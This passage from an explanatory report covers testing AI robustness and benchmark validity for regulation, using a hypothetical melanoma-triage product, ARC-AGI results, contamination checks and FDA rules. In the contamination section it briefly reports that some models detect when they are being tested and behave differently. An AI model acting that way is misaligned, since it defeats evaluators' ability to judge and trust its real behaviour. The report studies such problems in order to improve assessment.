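| External validation | Runs the unchanged software on patients from places that supplied no training data | Accuracy in those places at that time | Other places and later years |
| Subgroup analysis | Reports results separately by age, skin type or camera | Accuracy for those groups, if they are large enough | Groups nobody recorded |
| Corrupted inputs | Blurs, darkens or crops photographs with known answers | Stability under those changes at those strengths | Real conditions that differ from the simulation |
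| Reworded questions | Asks a language model the same thing in different words | Stability across those wordings | Wordings nobody tried |
| Worst-case search | Uses an algorithm to find the most damaging change of a certain type | That this search found nothing worse | What a better search might find |
| Formal guarantee | Proves that no change within a defined range alters the output | Stability for every input in that range | Inputs outside the range, and whether the output was right |

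The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. Its overview recommends combining them because each covers only part of robustness.

The third part, which ISO (2025) circulated as a draft in December 2025, covers the statistical methods. It would require an organisation to describe the system's intended domain, list the changes the system should withstand, and set a threshold for each before testing. The organisation would then compare performance under normal and changed conditions, and could use pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition being tested. Some tests don't need known correct answers because they only check whether the output changes.

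Suppose the company photographs 400 melanomas once in bright light and once in dim light, and allows sensitivity to drop by at most five percentage points. The software catches 352 in both photographs, 20 only in bright light and 8 only in dim light, so sensitivity falls from 93% to 90%. The formula for paired results used earlier gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 5.6 points for the drop.

Under the draft's wording, the software is robust in this respect because the measured drop is below the threshold. But the interval extends beyond five points, so a cautious assessor would ask for more photographs, as in a non-inferiority test. ISO's 2021 overview calls for an appropriate statistical test before the decision. Software could also pass with low accuracy, for example if it catches 60% of melanomas in bright light and 59% in dim light.

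Formal methods can remove the uncertainty of sampling, but only within a narrow range. For a photograph *x*, a typical property is:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In words, every photograph that differs from this one by at most ε gets the same answer. Verification can end with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and the methods can be hard to apply to large networks, according to the second part of the series (ISO, 2023).

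AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in its guide to robustness that guarantees of stable output are usually local. An engineer might verify that a classifier still recognises a particular photograph of a car after rotating it by five degrees, but this doesn't guarantee the same for other photographs. The output also doesn't have to be right, so software that recommends reassurance for every lesion would meet the guarantee because its answer never changes.

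Worst-case search takes less computation than proof and can still reveal weaknesses that random testing misses. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a search for the combination of objects and backgrounds that most reduces image classifiers' accuracy. On 18 classifiers not used in the search, average accuracy was 42.4% with that combination, compared with 49.8% with random backgrounds. With new photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points across 14 classifiers. The triage company could search in the same way for the worst combination of skin tone, lighting and camera.

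Following these ISO documents gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards can do that. ISO still lists the third part as under development, although voting on the draft has closed. AESIA expects the main European standard on accuracy and robustness to be prEN 18229-2, which was also a draft when AESIA published its guide. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that providers can work out from general standards which tests and thresholds suit their product. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared, regularly updated collection of good practice.

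### People on the rebuilt ImageNet test

Models can score lower on new data even when it is carefully collected to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the image collection ImageNet, using 10,000 photographs from the same website and period. Online workers checked the photographs under the original instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new set. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

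Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores on the new test set. Sampling error could account for about one point. If developers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, the newest models should have gained least on the new set, but each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a small difference in the images themselves. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old set.

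A provider could respond that harder images would lower anyone's score. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five people trained for the task. Each labelled 1,000 images from the old set and 1,000 from the new one, shuffled together. Because many photographs show several things, an answer counted as right if it named any of them.

| | Old images | New images | Change |
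|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, an older model | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
| Weakest person | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Best person on the old images | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% | −0.6 |

FixRes scored slightly higher than the average person on the old images but five points lower on the new ones, where even the weakest person beat it. A company that had tested people only on the old set could truthfully have reported parity with humans, but the claim would not have held on the new photographs, even though they came from the same website.

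The five people were members of the research team, and three had seen the test images at least six months earlier, but the two who had never seen them were just as stable. The experiment is a strong reason to include a human baseline in robustness tests. If the software loses eight points in dim light and dermatologists lose seven, the photographs have probably become harder to read. If the dermatologists lose nothing, the photographs still contain the information and the software fails to use it.

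These models are now old, and their exact scores matter less than the design. The triage company could copy the design cheaply by asking its 20 dermatologists to grade some photographs from a new region along with the original ones.

### New hospitals and new employers

In medicine, the best-known failure of this kind involves software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records systems, built the software into its product, and hundreds of hospitals had access to it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

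Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but researchers in Michigan measured 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. Epic had defined sepsis differently, which probably explains part of the gap. If so, external validation revealed a problem with the original measurement as well as a shift in data or conditions.

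Hiring software may transfer even less well. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) took models that predicted whether new employees at one firm would stay for 90 days and applied them to applicants at other firms. The six resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.514, where 0.5 is chance. Firms differ in pay, managers and working hours, so the same application may well predict a long stay at one firm and a short stay at another, which would be concept shift. A provider that validated its product at one employer would have little evidence that it works at another.

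### Reworded and altered questions

With language models, the wording of a question can also change from user to user. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled each other out. A company that reported only accuracy would not notice that a patient's result could depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

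A stable score can also be a bad sign. One of the four systems, SlideChat, was about as accurate when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one, so it was evidently getting many answers from the questions alone. A robustness test should therefore include changes that ought to alter the answer, such as replacing an image of a harmless mole with one of a melanoma.

In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, Suhana Bedi's team replaced the right answer in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was the only correct option in 68 cases. According to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, DeepSeek then got six questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026)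 also reports large drops when no option was correct, although one model improved on the Polish version.

According to The Decoder, the results raise doubts about whether the models reason or match familiar patterns. But the new format may be harder, because a test-taker has to rule out every option instead of recognising the right one. Doctors' scores on the same altered questions would help show which explanation is right. The six models that Bedi and colleagues tested are also old. They include GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, according to PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*

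Tests of newer models give mixed results:

- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed how competition mathematics problems were laid out in 13 ways. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%.
- For *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to predict what 684 short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time with the inputs from a public benchmark, but scored about 19.5 points lower with new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the new ones.
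- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.
- *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disturbed long scientific tasks in 13 ways. Average accuracy across eight models fell from 88.7% to 83.2%. Under disturbance, GPT-5.6 scored 82.2%, lower than the older GPT-5.5 at 85.9%.

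GPT-5.4 was one of the most stable models when the layout changed, but it was fragile when people made typos. A provider that calls a model "robust" without naming the type of change tells the buyer very little. The provider also cannot assume that the model will remain robust after an update.

Rewording a question doesn't always affect accuracy. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), most models were about as accurate on rephrased questions as on the originals. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested lower case, brand names and abbreviations. These changes lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points and raised it by at most 1.3, but misspelling a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. Both systems look up facts in a record or table, which may make their answers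 less sensitive to wording.

### When the ranking survives

The rebuilt ImageNet test lowered every score but hardly changed the order of the models. The leader came third and the fourth-placed model came first, with almost identical scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models and tasks that included satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many of them, accuracy on old and new data followed a line:

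$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the two datasets. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on this scale for the new ImageNet set. When *a* is positive, a model that does better on the old data should also do better on the new data.

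A ranking that holds when scores fall is more useful to a buyer than to a regulator. Suppose three products catch 94%, 91% and 88% of melanomas on the benchmark, and 86%, 82% and 78% in a new region. A hospital that has decided to buy one would choose the same product either way. A regulator that requires 90% would have approved two products on the benchmark results, although none reaches 90% in the new region. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet scores don't transfer reliably to other image tests, but that rankings transfer better.

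Even the buyer needs some evidence from its own setting, because the pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one when they tested models that detect tumours in tissue samples on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Staining and imaging methods differed between the hospitals. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

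*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that models that did better on the old data sometimes did worse on the new data. This happened on the same tissue slides and on four of five other datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. Skin photographs often have both, as disputed diagnoses and ink marks.

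How well a ranking of language models holds depends on what changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the models' original and new rankings was 0.91 after changes to punctuation and spacing, but 0.67 after changes to quotation marks. It would therefore help the hospital to test its two or three preferred products on a few hundred of its own cases. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) examines whether such a test could use predicted errors instead of correct answers. The method's reliability depends on how well the models' errors are predicted, and the researchers tested it on only two datasets.

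### Watching for change after release

Since the AI Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, the company also needs a way to notice when data or conditions shift after the sale. ISO's draft would have organisations regularly collect data that represent current use and apply the same thresholds as before release, with more frequent checks for riskier systems. The draft also covers changes to the product. Moving a neural network to different hardware can alter its calculations slightly, and a system that keeps learning needs testing on both old and new data.

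The company can monitor how incoming photographs differ from the test set, for example in brightness, sharpness and phone model. It can also track how many lesions the software flags. Finding out which patients actually had melanoma is the most informative check, but also the slowest.

When few lesions are melanomas, tracking the share of lesions flagged reveals a drop in specificity much sooner than a drop in sensitivity. At 2% prevalence and with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the software should flag 11.6% of lesions. If a new camera doubles the false-alarm rate, so that specificity drops to 80%, the share rises to 21.4%, and the company would notice within a few hundred photographs. If sensitivity falls to 50% instead, the share drops only to 10.8%. The company would need about 12,000 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting that change, and by then the software would have missed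 around 120 melanomas.

Checking a sample of reassured patients would reveal the problem much sooner. If a dermatologist examined 500 of them at random, they would find, on average, about one missed melanoma at normal sensitivity and between five and six after the fall. If the company set an alarm at four missed melanomas, it would detect the fall about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time.

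A cheaper but less dependable check that a company can use is to watch for a drop in the confidence a model reports. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), many medical and general language models stayed about as confident when rewording a case changed their answer.

Doctors see problems that the company can't, so AESIA advises providers to give deployers the means to observe and report degradation, including dashboards of robustness measures. It also expects deployers to have enough training to interpret the dashboards. A small surgery is unlikely to study a dashboard, so the company would do better to analyse the data centrally and send the surgery a plain warning.

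### Changes that nobody foresaw

No set of tests can cover every possible input. A colour picture of ten by ten pixels can take about 10^722 forms. Most of them are noise, but even the realistic ones are too many to test. ISO's 2021 overview states that testing is unlikely to cover enough variation to guarantee performance. A critic could conclude that a provider can never demonstrate robustness, and that the legal requirement is therefore meaningless.

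The best reply is to narrow the claim to a stated operating range, such as photographs of adults taken with listed phones, from 10 to 30 centimetres away and above a minimum level of light and sharpness. The company can then claim that sensitivity stays above 90% throughout that range. An assessor can try to disprove this by testing photographs sampled from the range, including its edges. ISO's 2023 standard gives a comparable example for face-detection software, with limits on face size, camera angle and how much of the face is visible.

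The software can also check most of these conditions itself and reject photographs that don't meet them. Under AESIA's guide, high-risk systems should similarly detect when they are operating outside their intended domain and be able to stop safely.

A provider could abuse this by choosing a range so narrow that the software only grades easy photographs. The range therefore has to fit the intended purpose, and the provider should report what share of real photographs the software accepts. If it declines 30% of those from general practice, doctors have to assess those patients without it. Any comparison with dermatologists should also show how the dermatologists did on the photographs the software declined. Otherwise, the software could appear to match them by avoiding difficult cases.

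An operating range also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Suppose a phone update automatically smooths skin in photographs and blurs the irregular border of a melanoma. The photographs would still pass the checks on distance, light and phone model, and perhaps the one on sharpness. The company might discover the problem only when dermatologists examined patients whose melanomas the software had missed.

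## What is a score worth once a benchmark is saturated or leaked?

A benchmark can lose its value even if the patients, phones and surgeries stay the same. Systems may improve until almost all of them score near the maximum, or their developers may learn what is in the test. If the triage company's software scores 98% on a well-known set of photographs, an assessor needs to know how many rival systems score the same and whether the photographs were in its training data.

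### Differences near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. Suppose the company's software gets 490 of 500 photographs right, a score of 98% with a 95% interval of about 96.4% to 98.9%. A rival gets 495 right, or 99%. In the best case for the rival, its five mistakes are all among the company's ten, so the two products differ on five photographs and the rival is right on all of them. Five tossed coins all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even this result is not significant at the 5% level. The rival would need a score of at least 99.2% for the difference to be significant.

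Wrong labels make high scores even harder to interpret. If the answer key had the average error rate of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated, 16 or 17 of the 500 labels would be wrong, and flawless software would score about 96.7%. Software that scored 99% would have to reproduce at least 11 of those mistakes, which might mean it had learned from the answer key.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are merely indistinguishable, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the noise in that gap:

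$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

The index is close to 1 when the five models' scores are close together and close to 0 when they are well separated. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

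The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the top five models on that benchmark score between 88% and 90%, its index is about 0.81. With the full 10,000 questions, the same gap is more than four standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When they used the full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

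The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high on a benchmark where every model does badly. A larger test set automatically lowers the index by reducing the noise, which may explain part of the link between the index and test set size.

### How quickly scores rise

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how short a test's useful life can be. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3.0% on 14 May 2025. It treats scores below 5% as mostly noise, so the benchmark was then too hard to rank the models reliably.

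The foundation also runs a yearly competition on a private set of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition, which closed that November, scored 24.03%. In the results of 4 December 2026, the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Between two and ten members of the public tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. The reported human score of 100% therefore shows that people can solve every task, but few individuals would solve them all. A system that scores 91% may well do better than the average person.

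Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI had announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%, along with a mathematics benchmark (98%) and a cybersecurity benchmark (100%).

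That 99.9% came from one of the two test setups described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long conversations. The table also includes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and results for a Google model, taken from Faisal.

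| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The benchmark is saturated in the adapted setup but still distinguishes between models in the standard one. The setup can matter more than how long the model reasons. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points above its best score in the standard setup.

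Because the AI Act covers whole systems, a provider that sells the model with such features can reasonably report the adapted score, as long as it describes the setup. But it can't compare that score with a rival's standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this kind of mistake, which TNW had also made. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

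Extra software can also make a result much more expensive. Chollet and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers on ARC-AGI-2, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. If the triage company got its test score by running the software 50 times on each photograph, the product would have to do the same in the surgery for the score to apply.

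### A minimum requirement instead of a ranking

A test that no longer ranks products can still keep bad ones off the market. New car models, for example, have to pass crash tests before sale. Almost every model passes, so buyers can't use the results to pick the safest car, but the tests still protect people because a model that failed would be unfit for sale.

A health authority could use a saturated set of photographs in the same way. It might require every triage product to catch at least 95% of the melanomas in sharp, well-lit photographs. If all five products on the market pass, the result doesn't help a hospital choose between them, but the authority can still reject a sixth that catches 80%.

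Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task. It is a problem when the models still differ in ways the test can't detect. If a test is used as a minimum requirement, the pass mark has to reflect the harm that errors cause, the cases have to fit the intended use, and developers must not be able to pass by learning the answers. Leakage is worse for a regulator than saturation because a leaked test can neither rank products nor screen out bad ones.

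### What a perfect score leaves open

Even software that makes no mistakes on a test may make them in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the triage software catches all 300 melanomas in a test, it could still miss up to about 1% of melanomas, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If doctors used it on a million lesions a year, of which 2% were melanomas, it could miss up to about 200 melanomas a year despite its perfect score. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

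The cases have to be independent and representative, and melanomas that the software saw in training are worth nothing.

For rare, severe harms, the number of test cases needed soon becomes impractical. To show that the software causes a certain disaster in no more than one in 100,000 lesions, the company would need to test it on about 300,000 lesions without one occurring. It needs far fewer if it can identify the dangerous cases in advance. Suppose the disaster only happens when the software misses a fast-growing type of melanoma, which makes up one in 1,000 lesions. If the software catches all 300 melanomas of this type in a test, it probably misses at most 1% of them, which is one in 100,000 of all lesions. The company then needs 300 cases instead of 300,000, though they may take years to collect.

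This doesn't work for harms nobody has thought of, so for those the company has to rely on precautions in the design and on following patients after the sale. For example, the software could prompt doctors to refer any lesion that has grown quickly, whatever the photograph looks like.

### How a test gets into the training

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 test photographs were in the training data, and the software gets all of those right but only 80% of new ones. It will score 84%. The company may not know about the overlap, especially if it built the product on a general image model that another firm trained on pictures from the internet.

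Developers can also tune a model to a test without any item leaking. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this works for puzzles that a computer can check. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, has it solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the process. After millions of such puzzles, hardly anything in the private test is new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

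As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. The reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark's own colour code does, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material. It doesn't show that private tasks had leaked, because the public tasks use the same code, and it doesn't show how much the training raised the score.

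Repeated testing has a similar effect, because developers learn a little from every score about what works. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), ARC's designers suspected overfitting after about 10,000 evaluations in four years of competitions. Chollet and colleagues describe a safeguard for ARC-AGI-2, in which entrants get interim scores on one set of 120 tasks and final scores on a different 120.

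Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so their test results may not predict how they behave in real use.

### Detecting leaks and tuning

The most direct check for a leak is to search the training data for the test items. Usually only the provider can do this, and a search for exact copies will miss cropped or recompressed photographs. An assessor can ask the provider to search by visual similarity and list the matches.

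Outsiders can check whether a model knows something it could not have got from the question, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with the colour code. They can also give a language model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A positive result is strong evidence that the model has seen the question before, but a negative one proves little, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

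A third method is to compare scores on familiar items with scores on fresh ones. If the company's software scores 84% on the 1,000 old photographs and 80% on 500 new ones, the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.2 to 8.2 points. That includes zero, so the company could miss the leak. With 1,000 new photographs and the same scores, the interval would be about 0.6 to 7.4 points. But the gap may also arise because the new photographs are harder, which the company could check by showing both sets to dermatologists, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test.

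Fresh items affect some models much more than others. In the short-program test described earlier, new inputs sharply lowered GPT-5.2's score but not Gemini 3 Pro's, though contamination may be only part of the reason. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data is better evidence because they controlled the training data.

Observers often suspect a leak without having proof. Akhtar and colleagues cite a warning by OpenAI that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, increasingly reflect whether a model has trained on the software projects in the test. TasteVal, the test of experiment design, appeared in October 2026. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra was leading it, and Mowshowitz thought leakage might have contributed to the score.

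### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Stops developers from copying items | Outsiders can't find wrong labels | Developers train on similar items |
| Fresh items | Ensures that no item was in the training data | New cases and new labels each time | New items may be easier or harder |
| Harder tasks | Separates the best systems again | New tasks and a new human baseline | The tasks may no longer fit the intended purpose |
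| Test held by a third party | Stops the provider from choosing cases or hiding results | Fees, and access to the product | The third party makes mistakes that nobody else can see |

Keeping a benchmark private may not be enough to delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example before the latest results.

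A private test set can also leak when a tester sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, because the questions pass through the developer's servers. Chollet and colleagues therefore call the set they use for such models "semi-private" and accept some risk of leakage. The triage company can avoid this risk by giving the tester its software to run on a computer with no connection to the company.

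The triage company's clearest protection against leakage is to test on photographs taken after it has frozen a version of the software, because they can't have been in that version's training data. But if one lesion in 50 is a melanoma, the company would have to photograph about 5,000 lesions to get 100 melanomas, and then wait for biopsies and follow-up.

Harder tasks are expensive too. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a studio to design games and tested about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 per 90-minute session. If each person did one session, that would come to about $57,500 before bonuses. Running GPT-6 Astra on the test at maximum effort in the standard setup cost $26,098. Six months after the launch, OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated, and Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

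Regulators can't easily replace a legal requirement that often, and harder cases are not always more relevant. A test set full of rare tumours would separate the best triage products but show little about how well they perform in ordinary general practice. A health authority could keep its old test set as a minimum requirement and use a new, harder one to compare products.

### Secret tests and the right to reply

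A third party can protect a test's value by keeping it secret, but the provider then can't examine the evidence against its product. Suppose a notified body runs the triage software on 100 melanomas from a secret test, finds that it misses 12, and refuses the certificate. The provider may reasonably suspect that several of the 12 were really harmless moles, given how often the eight pathologists disagreed.

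Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, and the Act provides for appeals. A score alone would hardly count as detailed reasons. But if the notified body hands over the 12 photographs, the company can train its software on them and pass next time without improving on other melanomas.

An independent pathologist could re-examine the disputed slides under a duty of confidentiality and tell both sides how many labels were wrong. The pathologist should also re-read some undisputed slides, to avoid favouring the company. The notified body could instead disclose the 12 cases and retire them. This would give the company a full chance to reply, but the notified body would have to find new biopsied melanomas of similar difficulty after every refusal.

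The notified body can disclose a lot about the test without making it unusable. It can describe where the photographs came from, how many pathologists read each slide, and how the errors break down by skin type and camera. It could also publish test sets it no longer uses, so that outsiders can judge the quality of its labels.

### When the human baseline gets old

A human baseline can go out of date even if the test's photographs and answer key remain sound. Suppose a company's brochure compares its software with dermatologists who took a test in 2019 without AI. They caught 80% of the melanomas, and the software catches 84%. If dermatologists who now work with AI catch 88% of the same melanomas, a patient would be better off seeing one of them than relying on the software alone.

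The old result still supports a claim about unaided dermatologists, if the software ran on the same photographs under comparable conditions. It also remains relevant where doctors have no AI. A claim about current care needs a new baseline from doctors using their normal tools. The company can't assume that today's dermatologists would match the old score without AI, because some doctors may have lost skill by relying on it, as the colonoscopy study suggested.

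A new baseline would also be hard to interpret, because doctors who use AI are no longer independent of it. If ten dermatologists consult the same product, they may share its mistakes, and comparing software with them partly means comparing it with that product. If they use the triage company's own software, the comparison is partly between that software and itself. The dermatologists' opinions would also make a poor answer key. Even a study meant to test people without AI can have this problem if participants answer online and secretly consult a chatbot.

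Tools also affect how to read existing human baselines. ARC Prize's human figure for each ARC-AGI-3 level is the median number of actions among people who finished it, which leaves out those who gave up. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. In a separate setup, the model could also write and run its own programs. ARC Prize warns that those results came from different conditions, because the people it tested had neither these tools nor a scratch pad.

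The company should therefore state when it collected its baseline and which tools the doctors had. It could check an old baseline by asking a new group of dermatologists to judge a random sample of the original photographs, half of them with their usual AI and half without. If the unaided scores match the old ones, the old baseline still describes unaided doctors, and the difference between the two halves shows how far above it the software would now have to score to match current practice.

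## Where do regulators already accept such comparisons?

Regulators already use comparisons, despite leaked tests and ageing baselines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares new medical software with older products and with unaided doctors. NIST runs companies' face recognition software on photographs the companies have never seen. UN vehicle rules use a hypothetical careful driver as a benchmark for automated cars.

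### Comparison with an older device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Makers of class III devices need full premarket approval. Makers of most class II devices can instead show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

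This puts a comparison with another product into law. It has the same weakness as a leaderboard, because a device equivalent to a mediocre predicate is also mediocre. The FDA can reduce this problem through special controls, requirements that apply to every device of a given type.

In the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the FDA moved devices that help dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions from class III to class II and set special controls for them. Under these controls, doctors who use the device must be more accurate than doctors who don't. The device alone must also catch at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, such as melanomas, unless the maker gives a clinical justification for a lower figure. The FDA set no minimum specificity, but the maker must justify the device's specificity.

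The FDA also controls how makers choose the test cases. Dermatologists or other typical users must select the lesions, and the maker must justify the number and range of harmless lesions that look like cancer. The maker must also justify its source of correct answers and report results by factors such as age, body site and skin type.

One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 90%. The FDA's rule requires testing to "demonstrate" 90% but doesn't mention the interval, so a device could pass a small study even if its true sensitivity were well below 90%.

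Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought there was too little information to set special controls, and some opposed the move to class II. The FDA disagreed, partly because doctors use these devices only as an extra source of information. It responded to the panel's concerns by adding the 90% minimum and requiring follow-up data after clearance, unless the evidence from before sale makes that data unnecessary.

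The triage company could not use this route because the FDA limited this class of devices to use by doctors trained in diagnosing skin cancer. The FDA would need more data before accepting such devices for triage or general screening.

The FDA expects similar evidence in radiology. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes rules under which makers of software that marks suspicious areas on certain images must show that it improves doctors' performance in reading them. The FDA warns that the result can depend on how many marks the software makes and whether doctors see the marks during or after their own reading. It accepts studies on stored images because a trial in clinics may need too many patients when a disease is rare.

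### DermaSensor's results

The triage system's closest American counterpart is DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. It is a handheld probe that shines light on a lesion, analyses what scatters back, and displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". No suitable predicate device existed, so the FDA created a new class II type for it. Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces the FDA's public decision summary.

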